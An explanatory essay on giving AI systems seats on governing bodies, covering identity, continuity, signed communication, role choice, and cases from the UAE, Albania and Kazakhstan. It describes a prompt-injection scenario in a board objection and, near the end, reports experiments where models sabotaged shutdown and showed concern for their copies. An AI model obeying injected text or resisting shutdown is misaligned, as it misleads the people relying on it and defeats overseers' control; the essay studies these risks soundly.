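# Giving AI Systems and Robots a Reliable Identity, Continuity and Secure Communication in Governance

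## What an AI system needs before it can take part in governance

An AI system takes part in governance when a public body, company or association gives it a regular place in its decision-making. The decisions may be binding, like a budget or a water allocation, or they may only advise whoever has the final say. In both cases the body expects the system's input at set points, records it and gives it some weight. Such a place is a seat, whether it carries a right to advise, a delegated power or a vote. A few governments and companies have begun to give AI systems seats.

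When a council asks an AI system to assess every planning application, its members need to know which system it is, because they will dispute its output, rely on it, and want somebody to answer for it when it is wrong. They don't need to know this when a councillor uses a chatbot as a tool to shorten a speech, because that councillor decides when to use it, reads the result and answers for it.

Lawyers disagree about whether any AI system is more than a tool. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the "mere tool" description explains less and less. Their example is an agent that plans a poetry reading and settles the venue, guest list and schedule clashes, which its user had not thought about. They quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin for the opposite view, that law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. A governing body can let an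 AI system take part without settling this dispute, because participation depends on what the body does with the system's output. Participation also does not depend on consciousness, which Arbel and colleagues do not claim AI systems have.

### One exchange on a river-basin board

A hypothetical board divides the water of one river basin among towns, farms, a hydroelectric dam and the wetlands downstream. People hold eight of its nine seats, and an AI system holds the ninth. The board meets monthly, sets the releases from the reservoir and sends longer-term recommendations to the regional government.

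At the March meeting, the chair asks the ninth seat whether the board can cut the August release to irrigators by ten per cent and still keep the wetlands above their minimum flow. A paper comes back within a minute. It recommends a cut of six per cent, cites four river gauges and promises a report on fish counts in April.

When people say "the AI" wrote the paper, they could mean several things. The **model** is the trained network, defined completely by its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone who has the weights can make an exact copy, and the same model may be answering thousands of other customers at the same moment. An **instance** is a running copy of the model with its own context, such as the one that handled the chair's question. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one user's chat session, but counts a new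 instance each time the user asks for a reply to be regenerated. The **session** is the bounded period of interaction, here the March meeting. When it ends, the instance keeps nothing from it unless other software has stored it.

The **agent** is the model together with whatever lets it act. For the ninth seat, that means standing instructions on basin law, a file of past papers, a connection to the gauges and permission to submit papers to the board's secretary. The agent acts for a **principal**, here the regional water authority. The **operator**, here a contractor, runs the agent and controls its instructions, memory and keys. A different firm trained the model and may not know about the board.

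These distinctions matter in practice because each kind of identification picks out a different thing. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity* that people who confuse them end up solving the wrong problem. A fingerprint computed from the weights identifies the model but is the same for every deployment of it, so it cannot single out the board's agent. A grant of authority from the water authority shows on whose behalf the agent acts, but not which model is running.

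### Three properties that human arrangements do not expect

Passports, fingerprints and employment records are all based on the assumption that their holder has a single body that lasts. Otsuka and colleagues name three properties of AI agents that break this assumption: the same model can give different outputs to the same input, anyone with the model's files can copy it, and by default it keeps no memory between sessions.

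**Varying output.** A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely fragment, the same question often gets different answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 fragments. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

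The answers differ because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly alters the total. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order. Other customers' requests can therefore change which of two almost equally likely words the system picks, and the texts differ from there. With rewritten software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard version finished in 26. An operator willing to accept the slower speed could remove this source of variation, but only for identical inputs, which excludes reworded questions.

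The board would be troubled if the system changed its recommendation between runs, rather than just its wording, and several researchers have found such reversals. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 American appeal cases on which the judges had split and asked three models, 20 times each, which side should win. The models, all from 2024 and long since superseded, gave both answers on between 10.6% and 50.4% of the cases. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only that the model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

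Later models vary too, by very different amounts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two answers was better on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and repeated the identical test three times. The overall scores differed by about one point, but the outcome changed between runs on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used an earlier version of the same benchmark and measured 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the gap between their figures does not rank the models, but a board would have to measure its own agent because the results vary so much.

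Yorke also found that a rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where a separate run had shown a tie, but only around 5% where it had shown a clear preference. This is a problem for a governing body because a ninth voice could be decisive on close questions. A human member who changes position overnight can explain what changed, whereas the agent's recommendation may change when nothing else has. An operator could also rerun the question until a convenient answer appeared and file only that one, and the other eight members would see nothing unusual. Nor can anyone tell who is acting from the agent's behaviour, as they might recognise a colleague by their habits of argument.

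**Copying.** A board's rules on attendance, quorum and one vote per member depend on each person being in only one place at a time. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, people can copy a model file or an access key without limit, and no cryptographic test can tell the copy from the original. Arbel and colleagues distinguish copying the weights alone from copying them with the instructions, or with the whole conversation so far, and the results may behave quite differently.

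A story set in 2030 illustrates how hard it can be to trace an action to a particular AI agent. A household's assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Months later the FBI asks who used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that appears in the logs. The river-basin board could face a less dramatic version of this problem. Another instance of the model behind the ninth seat may be drafting the irrigators' submission for a different customer. A human member who did both jobs would clearly have a conflict of interest. Whether the AI member has one depends on what the two instances share, and the ordinary rules on conflicts offer no way to decide.

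By default, an AI system keeps no memory from one session to the next. When a person takes an oath of office, declares an interest or promises a report, the institution assumes that the same person will return next month and remember doing so. An AI instance that promises in March to report fish counts is gone by April. The April instance has a record of the promise only if the operator's software saved it to a file and loaded it again, and the operator could have edited that file. Human members with poor memories also rely on written records, but they can dispute a false entry from their own recollection, which the AI instance cannot do.

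Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for AI agents need to be designed from first principles, and that adapting human identity systems will fail. Chan and colleagues are more willing to borrow from existing systems that don't depend on a human body, such as aircraft tail numbers, serial numbers and the certificates that authenticate websites. These methods can label AI systems and check their messages, but they cannot supply the lasting person whom institutions have always assumed to stand behind the label. Otsuka and colleagues add that an AI agent has no legal personhood, so its standing always derives from the person or organisation it acts for.

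### Identity, continuity and secure communication

A seat held by an AI system has to pass three tests, one for each thing that a human member supplies without effort.

*Identity* means that others can tell who is acting. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Thin identity links an AI system's action to a responsible human or organisation, much as banking rules tie a payment to a known customer. Thick identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals. Thin identity is enough for a board that only wants somebody to answer for a bad forecast. Rewarding or penalising the agent itself would require thick identity, on which Arbel and colleagues see little progress.

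*Continuity* means that commitments and responsibilities carry over from one instance to the next. The report on fish counts is due in April whichever instance is running, and the ninth seat is still responsible for its March paper if the paper's forecast proves wrong in August.

*Secure communication* means that messages arrive unaltered from an authorised source. This applies both to the gauge readings the agent receives and to the papers it files.

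Chan and colleagues list three attacks on an AI system's ID that help separate these tests. In tampering, somebody changes the ID in transit, which is a failure of communication. In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that someone else created it. In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a real ID to a different instance. Both kinds of spoofing are failures of identity. The list does not cover continuity, and a system could resist all three attacks but still forget every promise it had made when the session ended.

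### What a digital signature proves

Digital signatures are the standard defence against altered and forged messages. Software generates a pair of very large numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software combines it with the private key to produce a short string of characters, the signature. Anyone can then run the message, the signature and the public key through a standard check, which fails if even a comma has changed or if the signer used a different private key. Computing the private key from the public key would take far too long to be practical.

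Proposals for AI identity build on this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes identifiers that software derives from a public key, so whoever holds the matching private key can prove control of the identifier. The paper pairs these with credentials, which are digitally signed statements about who an agent is or what it may do. The water authority might sign a credential stating that the holder of a certain key may file papers for the ninth seat.

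A valid signature on the March paper proves that somebody or something used the ninth seat's private key to sign that exact text. It does not prove that the key belongs to the ninth seat, so Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party confirm who owns it. A thief with a copy of the key could also produce valid signatures. An old message stays valid when someone sends it again, so the systems that Otsuka and colleagues review have the agent sign a timestamp and a single-use number with each request.

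The signature also proves nothing about the signer's judgement. Its mathematics can't show that the signer read the document, understood it or meant it, all of which people infer from a handwritten signature. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a perfectly authenticated agent can exceed its mandate a moment later because of a planted instruction, an invented tool call or a change in behaviour between model versions.

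### How the tests come apart

Each test can hold while the other two fail, and the ninth seat shows how.

Suppose that in April the contractor installs a new model and starts it with an empty memory file. The agent still signs with the registered key, and the register still names the contractor and the water authority, so the members know whose agent they are dealing with. Its identity is intact, at least in the thin sense, but it has lost its record of the promise about fish counts, so continuity has failed. If a landowner has also altered the gauge readings on their way to the agent, communication has failed too. Ramil and colleagues describe a deliberate form of the switch, in which an operator registers a valid identifier, earns a good reputation under it and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one.

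Now suppose the contractor leaves the model and the memory alone. The agent delivers the fish counts on time and stands by its March forecast. But its papers reach the secretary as ordinary email attachments, from an address that anyone could imitate. The seat has continuity, but the board cannot tell whether a paper was forged or edited on the way.

A system can also have secure communication without a reliable identity or continuity. Suppose the secretary's office has issued one key to the ninth seat's agent, a flood-forecasting service and the minute-taking software. All three are authorised, and every message arrives intact, but nobody can tell which of them sent it. The agent also starts each month with no record of the last. Shared keys are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations used them for their agents, while 21.9% treated agents as having separate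 identities.

A seat could pass all three tests and its agent could still give the board bad advice. A registered landowner might file a formal objection containing a hidden instruction for any AI system to recommend no cut. This is prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The objection would reach the right agent unaltered, from a source entitled to send it, and the agent's memory would be intact. If the agent followed the hidden instruction, its paper to the board would recommend no cut and still carry a valid signature.

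## Choosing the role: adviser, delegate or voting member

The harm that paper could do depends on the role the board has given the ninth seat. If the agent only advises, the eight human members can still notice that "no cut" makes little sense in a dry year. If it sets the water releases itself, the water may be gone before anyone reviews the decision. If it votes, the landowner's hidden instruction could break a tie. A body therefore has to choose the role before it designs the checks, because the role determines how strong the checks must be.

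### What each role demands of the river-basin board

An adviser makes recommendations but does not make the decision. Thin identity is enough, because the board only needs to know which contractor runs the agent and for whom. The record of past advice can be kept outside the agent. The secretary files every paper, so in August the members can compare the March forecast with the gauge readings. Signed papers and authenticated data meet most of the security needs. If the advice is bad, the board answers to the public for having followed it, and the contractor answers to the water authority under its contract. The danger is that members who have accepted forty sound papers may stop reading new ones, which would leave the adviser making the decisions.

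A delegate makes decisions within limits that the board has set. For example, the board might let the agent change the reservoir's release between meetings, by up to 5% in a day and 15% in a month. The agent's commands now go straight to the dam's control system, which has to verify that this particular agent holds the delegation and that the board has not withdrawn it. A key that the contractor shares among several programs can't identify the agent. Memory also matters more, because an instance that starts without a record of the month so far could use up the 15% a second time while keeping every command within the daily limit. A forged gauge reading could take effect within minutes, so the board needs checks on incoming data and an off switch that works without the agent's cooperation. If the agent drains the wetlands, the board is responsible for delegating the power and for the limits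 it chose, and the contractor is responsible for keeping the agent within them.

If the agent is a voting member, its vote counts as much as each of the eight people's votes. When all nine vote and a simple majority wins, the agent changes the result only if the people split four to four. In such a tie, anyone who could rerun the agent or add one altered reading to its files could decide the matter alone.

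The board would also have to be sure that the agent votes only once, which is difficult because it can be copied, and that the participant voting in June is the one appointed in January. Thin identity links the agent to the contractor, so members know whom to complain to, but this also suggests that the contractor is the real ninth member. To avoid that conclusion, somebody would have to show that the agent has thick identity, meaning lasting positions of its own. Changing the model would then amount to replacing the member without an appointment.

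Responsibility is hardest to assign when the agent is a voting member. A person who votes recklessly can lose their seat, their reputation and sometimes money. The agent has nothing comparable to lose, so the blame falls on whoever appointed it, on the contractor, or on the other eight members, four of whom may have voted the other way.

### Advisers to the UAE cabinet

On 2 September 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, review practice abroad and make recommendations. They also track around the clock whether decisions have been carried out. Mohammed Alketbi, an Emirati specialist in agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks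 in several steps with little supervision), told the state news agency, WAM (2026), that such systems would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability.

The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the new Advisor. This system may go beyond advice, but Khaleej Times does not specify which decisions it covers or who signs them. The AI is still advising if a minister approves each decision, but the Cabinet has delegated power if some are issued without a minister's approval. The government's wider plan points towards delegation. In April, WAM (2026) reported a target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making".

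It is unclear what became of an earlier, more formal plan. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed had announced that a National AI System would join the Cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026 and also advise the Ministerial Development Council. When he renamed that council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development in April 2026, WAM's report named a human chair, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and no AI member. The assistants launched in September work with ministers, and Khaleej Times does not mention the promised Cabinet seat. The assistants may have replaced that seat, or the seat may exist without publicity.

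A body can give an AI advisory member a fixed place on the agenda and in the minutes, so that everyone present sees the same advice and there is a record of it. A minister who consults an AI assistant in private can use the answer, ignore it or ask again without telling colleagues.

### Albania's Diella

Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the state's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which would make them "100% free of corruption". That role would have made it a delegate with an unusually large mandate. The government gave no details of human oversight or of protection against manipulation.

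Rama later described Diella's role much more narrowly. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, relaying a February 2026 report by El País, quotes him as saying that the government does not make Diella responsible for governing or for "final decisions". Its job is to process data and supply answers quickly. In the same report, Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, says its purpose is to spot irregularities among bidders and check whether they meet the requirements. He thinks it is too early to judge the results. Even in this narrower role, Diella could still have a lot of power, because a system that rules out bidders can decide a tender without choosing the winner. Rama has not dropped the larger ambition either. 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026) reported on 10 November that he had told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming to do procurement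 entirely with AI.

Diella's legal position is weaker than its title implies. The president's decree of 12 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The president then signed individual decrees for sixteen human ministers but none for Diella, as the Bulgarian report *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър* noted.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement in the Constitutional Court, which rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the judges held that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and created no new powers, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers between institutions. The Court therefore did not decide whether the constitution allows an AI system to be a minister.

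The Court did describe Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and said the decrees had not appointed it to the Council of Ministers. It also set out principles for public bodies that use AI. A technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" public powers, as quoted in Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD për Diellën* (2026), and responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the Court expects human oversight and a way to suspend a system when somebody may have manipulated its data.

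Diella's avatar has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, an actress at the National Theatre. NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për 'Diellën'* (2026) reports that her contract ran until 31 December 2025 and covered only the assistant on e-Albania. She sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, a private company and AKSHI, the state agency for digital services. She asked for one million euros and an immediate stop to the use of her image. The government denies misusing her image. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* quotes a statement to Politico in which the government's spokeswoman called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

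On 23 February 2026 the Administrative Court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar. Reports differ on what else it decided. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that the judge also refused damages. Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* describes only the refusal of a temporary measure, and the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in March that the main case was continuing. The second version is more likely, since the request was for interim protection. At that point no court had ruled on whether the government broke the contract.

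Bisha told Reuters that people now call her Diella and take her for a member of the government. The face people recognise doesn't identify the software or the official who answers for it, and it has tied the system's reputation to a woman who has no control over either. The government could change the face or the software without changing the other.

Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) accuse two former leaders of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of favouring companies in tenders as part of a structured criminal group. The two are Mirlinda Karçanaj, the agency's former director, and Hava Delibashi, her deputy. Two other defendants, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, allegedly intimidated competitors into withdrawing their appeals. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, from November 2026, reports that prosecutors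 have seized assets worth 40 million euros from Karçanaj and four others.

These are accusations, and none of the reports mentions a verdict. Police arrested Agasi in late August, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*, and the investigation was continuing in October. The High Court has replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a requirement to report twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*. The reported charges concern people's conduct in tenders, and nobody in these reports claims that Diella produced a corrupt result. But the accused ran the agency that built Diella, which the government was presenting as the solution to corrupt tenders.

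### A board vote in Kazakhstan

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, added an AI system called SKAI to its board as a "digital independent member" with the right to vote. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, described the arrangement at a government briefing that BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reported on 6 January. SKAI runs on the fund's own servers without access to the open internet and uses a Kazakh model that belongs to the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence.

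By January SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, which makes between 18 and 42 votes. It produced an opinion on every item and voted on that basis. Ospanov said that it had voted "for" on practically everything, as had the other members. This record cannot show whether SKAI would ever oppose the management, or whether its vote improved any decision. It also suggests that the vote has rarely, if ever, decided an outcome, and so that few outcomes would be affected if the vote turned out to be invalid.

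### Offices reserved for natural persons

The validity of SKAI's vote came into question almost at once. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment and published the reply, which TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported on 15 January. The regulator wrote that Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity, to sit on a board of directors. The rule is mandatory and applies to state-owned companies too. This is the regulator's reading, not a court judgment, and it is unclear whether the fund has since withdrawn SKAI's vote.

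Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, also requires every company director to be a natural person, under Section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law. A Delaware company can buy an AI system's analysis, give it to every director and record their views of it in the minutes, but it cannot count the system as a director, whatever its bylaws provide. Placing the system inside another company and appointing that company wouldn't avoid the rule, because a company isn't a natural person either.

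The Kazakh regulator's reply explained the reasoning behind such rules. An independent director is supposed to have professional judgement, owe personal and fiduciary duties, and be free of conflicts of interest. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put the company's interests before one's own, and courts enforce it against the director personally. An AI system would have no interests to set aside and no property to pay damages from, even if its analysis were as good as a professional's.

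The judges of Albania's Constitutional Court disagreed about how far this reasoning applies. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the eligibility rules for ministers do not apply to Diella because it is a program, not a person with legal capacity. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They concluded that presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the law on how the government is organised, and that the Court should have struck the provisions down.

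The majority's approach works as long as the title carries no power. A government can call a program a minister if a human takes every decision and answers for it. The approach would not help Samruk-Kazyna, because a counted vote is itself a power and someone eligible has to hold it.

### Whether an AI system should hold a seat at all

Changing the law would remove the legal obstacle, but it would not settle whether a body should have an AI member.

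Supporters first cite speed and breadth. Yaser Alshehhi, another of the Emirati experts WAM interviewed, said AI could help ministers trace the effects of a transport policy on the economy, the environment and society. The river-basin agent could likewise check a proposed cut against every irrigation licence, the dam's power contracts and the fish-breeding season within a minute. It could do all of this as an adviser. Delegating decisions to it would add some speed, because a river can rise between monthly meetings, but giving it a vote would add none. A supporter could answer that a board influenced by irrigators can ignore advice but has to count a vote. One vote in nine would seldom stop such a board, though, and requiring it to publish reasons whenever it departs from the advice would probably do more.

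Consistency is a better argument where personal ties have corrupted decisions. Rama calls Albania "a nation of cousins", and says that technology "has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals". A system that applied one published standard to every bidder would improve on officials who favour their relatives. But the reruns described earlier show that some models treat identical cases differently, and a standard applied evenly can still be a bad one. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that without integrity in the institutions behind it, AI could become "a black box that centralises power". If the government published the criteria and let outsiders rerun old cases, they could test for both inconsistency and a bad standard, whether or not the system held an office.

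Giving an agent a seat could also make the board more democratic. Irrigators can send a lawyer to every board meeting, while tenants who work evenings may never attend one. An agent could read ten thousand submissions in several languages and present the views of people who would otherwise go unheard, or argue for the interests of those who will need the river in fifty years. But somebody has to decide how much weight each group gets, and if the agent had a vote, that choice would directly affect the board's decisions. The tenants couldn't dismiss the agent if it misrepresented their views. They would be safer if it reported what they had written, let them correct the summary, and left the voting to members they could replace.

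The opposition in Albania asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Under the Constitutional Court's principle, the official who holds the power remains responsible for how it is used, which settles accountability for advisers and delegates. The principle is harder to apply to an AI system that votes. A named official who had to answer for every vote the system cast would want to approve each one first, and would then be the real member, using the system as a tool.

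The lack of a democratic mandate counts heavily against an AI minister but much less against an AI member of a water board. Judges and central bankers make important public decisions without being elected, and company directors answer to shareholders. A parliament could create an AI seat by statute, with a fixed term and a procedure for removal, although human appointees accept their duties knowingly and can resign over them. Ministers, unlike members of a technical board, are there to take political responsibility, which was the point of the Albanian dissent.

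Hidden control is the more serious worry, because whoever writes the agent's instructions can steer its vote without attending a meeting. The government had Diella's avatar deliver a speech in parliament that described Diella's loyalty as "mathematical". Ta Nea reported that Rama has joked that Diella is his daughter and "very loyal to her father". In Kazakhstan, a government ministry owns the model behind the "independent" member of a state fund's board.

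Defenders of AI seats can fairly reply that human members have patrons too, and that bribes go unrecorded, whereas an auditor can read an agent's instructions. This helps only if the auditor can confirm that the agent ran on the instructions on file, and if the operator cannot edit that file. Even then, the role matters, because a voting member with a hidden loyalty can cast its vote without convincing anyone, while an adviser with the same loyalty has to persuade eight people, some of whom know the river better than it does.

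## Deciding which entity holds the seat

Whichever role the board chooses, its resolution has to identify the appointee. This is easy with a human member, because the name, memory, opinions and legal duties all belong to one person. In an AI system these are separate parts, and the operator can replace any one of them without the others. If the resolution refers only to "the AI adviser", the members may disagree about whether it is still the adviser they appointed after the operator replaces a part.

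The board could appoint any of five candidates: the weights, one instance, a persona (the character that a model presents, with a name, a manner and professed values), the agent together with its memory, or a company or other legal entity that runs the system. The table shows, for each candidate, whether the board could still identify one participant as the same one after a change.

| Candidate | Copying | Memory loss | Changed prompt | New model |
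|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fails: every copy has an equal claim | Survives, because the weights never held the memory | Survives, even if the advice reverses | Ends |
| One instance | Fails if the copy includes the conversation | Ends | Usually ends, because the operator starts a new instance | Ends |
| Persona | Fails: others can prompt a model to play it | Keeps its manner but loses its promises | May become a different character | May survive, but no exact test exists |
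| Agent with its memory | Leaves two agents with one past, unless the board designates one | Ends, unless outside records can restore it | Depends on the size of the change | Depends on what carries over |
| Legal entity | Survives: copying software creates no second company | Survives, with its duties | Survives | Survives |

The board should worry about appointing the weights as its member, because the weights stay the same when the prompt changes. The contractor could replace the instruction "keep the wetlands above their minimum flow" with "give priority to irrigators", and the board would have to treat the result as the same member changing its mind.

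An instance is the right unit for working out what produced a particular paper, but if it held the seat, its term would end with the March meeting. A persona can outlast both the instance and the model, as a part in a play outlasts the actors. A persona is also the easiest for the public to recognise, as Albania found with Diella. But nobody can say how much a persona may change before it becomes a different one.

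The agent with its memory comes closest to what the members mean by "our adviser". Its weakness is that it can be replaced gradually, which Arbel and colleagues compare to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. An agent may receive updated weights, then new instructions, then a new context. Arbel and colleagues accept that psychological continuity alone does not settle when the original agent has ceased to exist. The board can settle this for its own purposes by deciding in advance which changes end the appointment.

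A legal entity passes every test, but only because it is distinct from the AI system. A company keeps its registration number, debts and contracts when its managers replace the model, the memory and the instructions. If a company held the seat, the members would always know whom to sue, but not whether the advice they received in August came from the same source as the advice they received in March.

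### What people address in a language model

Philosophers have asked a similar question about what "you" refers to when an ordinary user types it to a chatbot. In Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, David Chalmers of New York University argues that it refers to at least a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes it. This definition leaves open whether the system has a mind.

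Chalmers favours the view that someone talking to an LLM is addressing a virtual entity tied to a thread, the run of conversation whose memory connects one reply to the next. He rejects both the abstract model and the hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can move between chips in different data centres. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the virtual entity with an online shopping cart. A shop may run the cart on machines around the world, but the customer still deals with one cart, which is real and keeps its contents.

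On Chalmers's view, the ninth seat's March and April conversations involve the same interlocutor only if shared memory connects them. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which each office worker has one body but separate memories of work and home. Two threads on the same model would likewise be two interlocutors.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) objects that the test is too easy to pass. One could equally say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about the person typing, yet ELIZA and a modern model seem to differ in more than degree. This is a good reason not to infer a mind, or a right to a seat, from quasi-desires. The objection is weaker against the claim about where an interlocutor begins and ends, because a memory can connect two replies whether or not any belief lies behind them.

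On a competing view, people address a character that emerges in the conversation, and the model is something like an actor playing it. Several instances could then take turns producing the character's lines without breaking its continuity. This would be awkward for a water board, because the same character could appear in the irrigators' office having made different promises. Anyone who thinks the model is merely playing a role could also argue that the character's promises bind nobody, just as an actor's promises on stage don't.

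Arbel and colleagues define an agent as any collection of AI components that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. They borrow from John Locke the idea that mental states belong to one thinker when they work together to produce action, but they apply it only to behaviour. Two instances with separate memories but one shared goal would be two interlocutors for Chalmers, but might be one agent under this definition. A board should consider memory if it wants promises kept and goals if it fears collusion.

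### Where a system draws its own boundary

Asking an AI system which entity holds the seat doesn't settle the question, because "I" could consistently mean the weights, the current conversation, the character, or every instance working on a task. The choice can affect the system's behaviour. For example, ending a conversation that has its own goals is a full shutdown, but if all instances of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation shuts down nothing that matters to those goals because many others are still pursuing them.

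Some experimental evidence suggests that models respond differently to shutdown depending on what they are told will be shut down and whether they will run again. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether models would prevent their own shutdown. Arbel and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less, but the other models tested did not. When Palisade added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, resistance rose in every model that had already shown some.

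Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the results support it only weakly. The first change of wording affected one model, which has long since been replaced by newer ones, and the sentence about the only copy may have had an effect simply because it resembled stories in which a machine fights for survival. The experiment still shows that a few words can alter how a system acts when its own continuation is at stake.

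Developers already make choices that depend on the answer. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its Claude models, partly because some models had acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure a system only if the system's goals attach to its weights, rather than to a conversation or a group of instances.

### Why human liability might not be enough

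Thin identity requires tracing an action to a responsible person, which is hard when people have reasons to hide. Anyone who uses an AI agent risks liability for what it does, so even a careful user would, other things being equal, prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Starting another instance of an agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

Arbel and colleagues argue that perfect tracing would still leave a gap, because the person at the end of the trail may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. More importantly, that person may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. They draw a comparison with a Walmart employee who murders people. The law may hold the company liable if a manager ordered the killing or ignored warnings, but it also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have prevented the deaths by not carrying it out.

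They think AI agents resemble that employee in the relevant way. An agent's goals emerge from its training data, the rewards it received, the provider's instructions, the user's request and the situation it meets. Nobody controls all of these influences or knows exactly what goals they produced. An owner could watch every step, but then the agent would save no work. So Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to act on the agent directly, by taking its assets or withdrawing its permissions, when holding people liable would not be enough.

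That requires thick identity, which they explain using the twins Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two people. But suppose each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then happily confess to everything while Betty carries on, so the law must treat the pair as one. In both cases, punishment works only if the law takes account of whether the twins' goals are separate or shared.

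The river-basin board could face the same problem if the contractor also runs an agent for the irrigators. If both agents in practice pursue higher water releases to farms, suspending only the ninth seat's agent would achieve little, because the irrigators' agent would continue to pursue them. If their aims differ, suspending both would penalise one for the other's conduct. The board could not tell which case it faced by checking the agents' names, keys and software versions. Even researchers with full access to a model's weights can rarely read its goals from them, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

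### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem of reading goals by creating a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or **A-corp**, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

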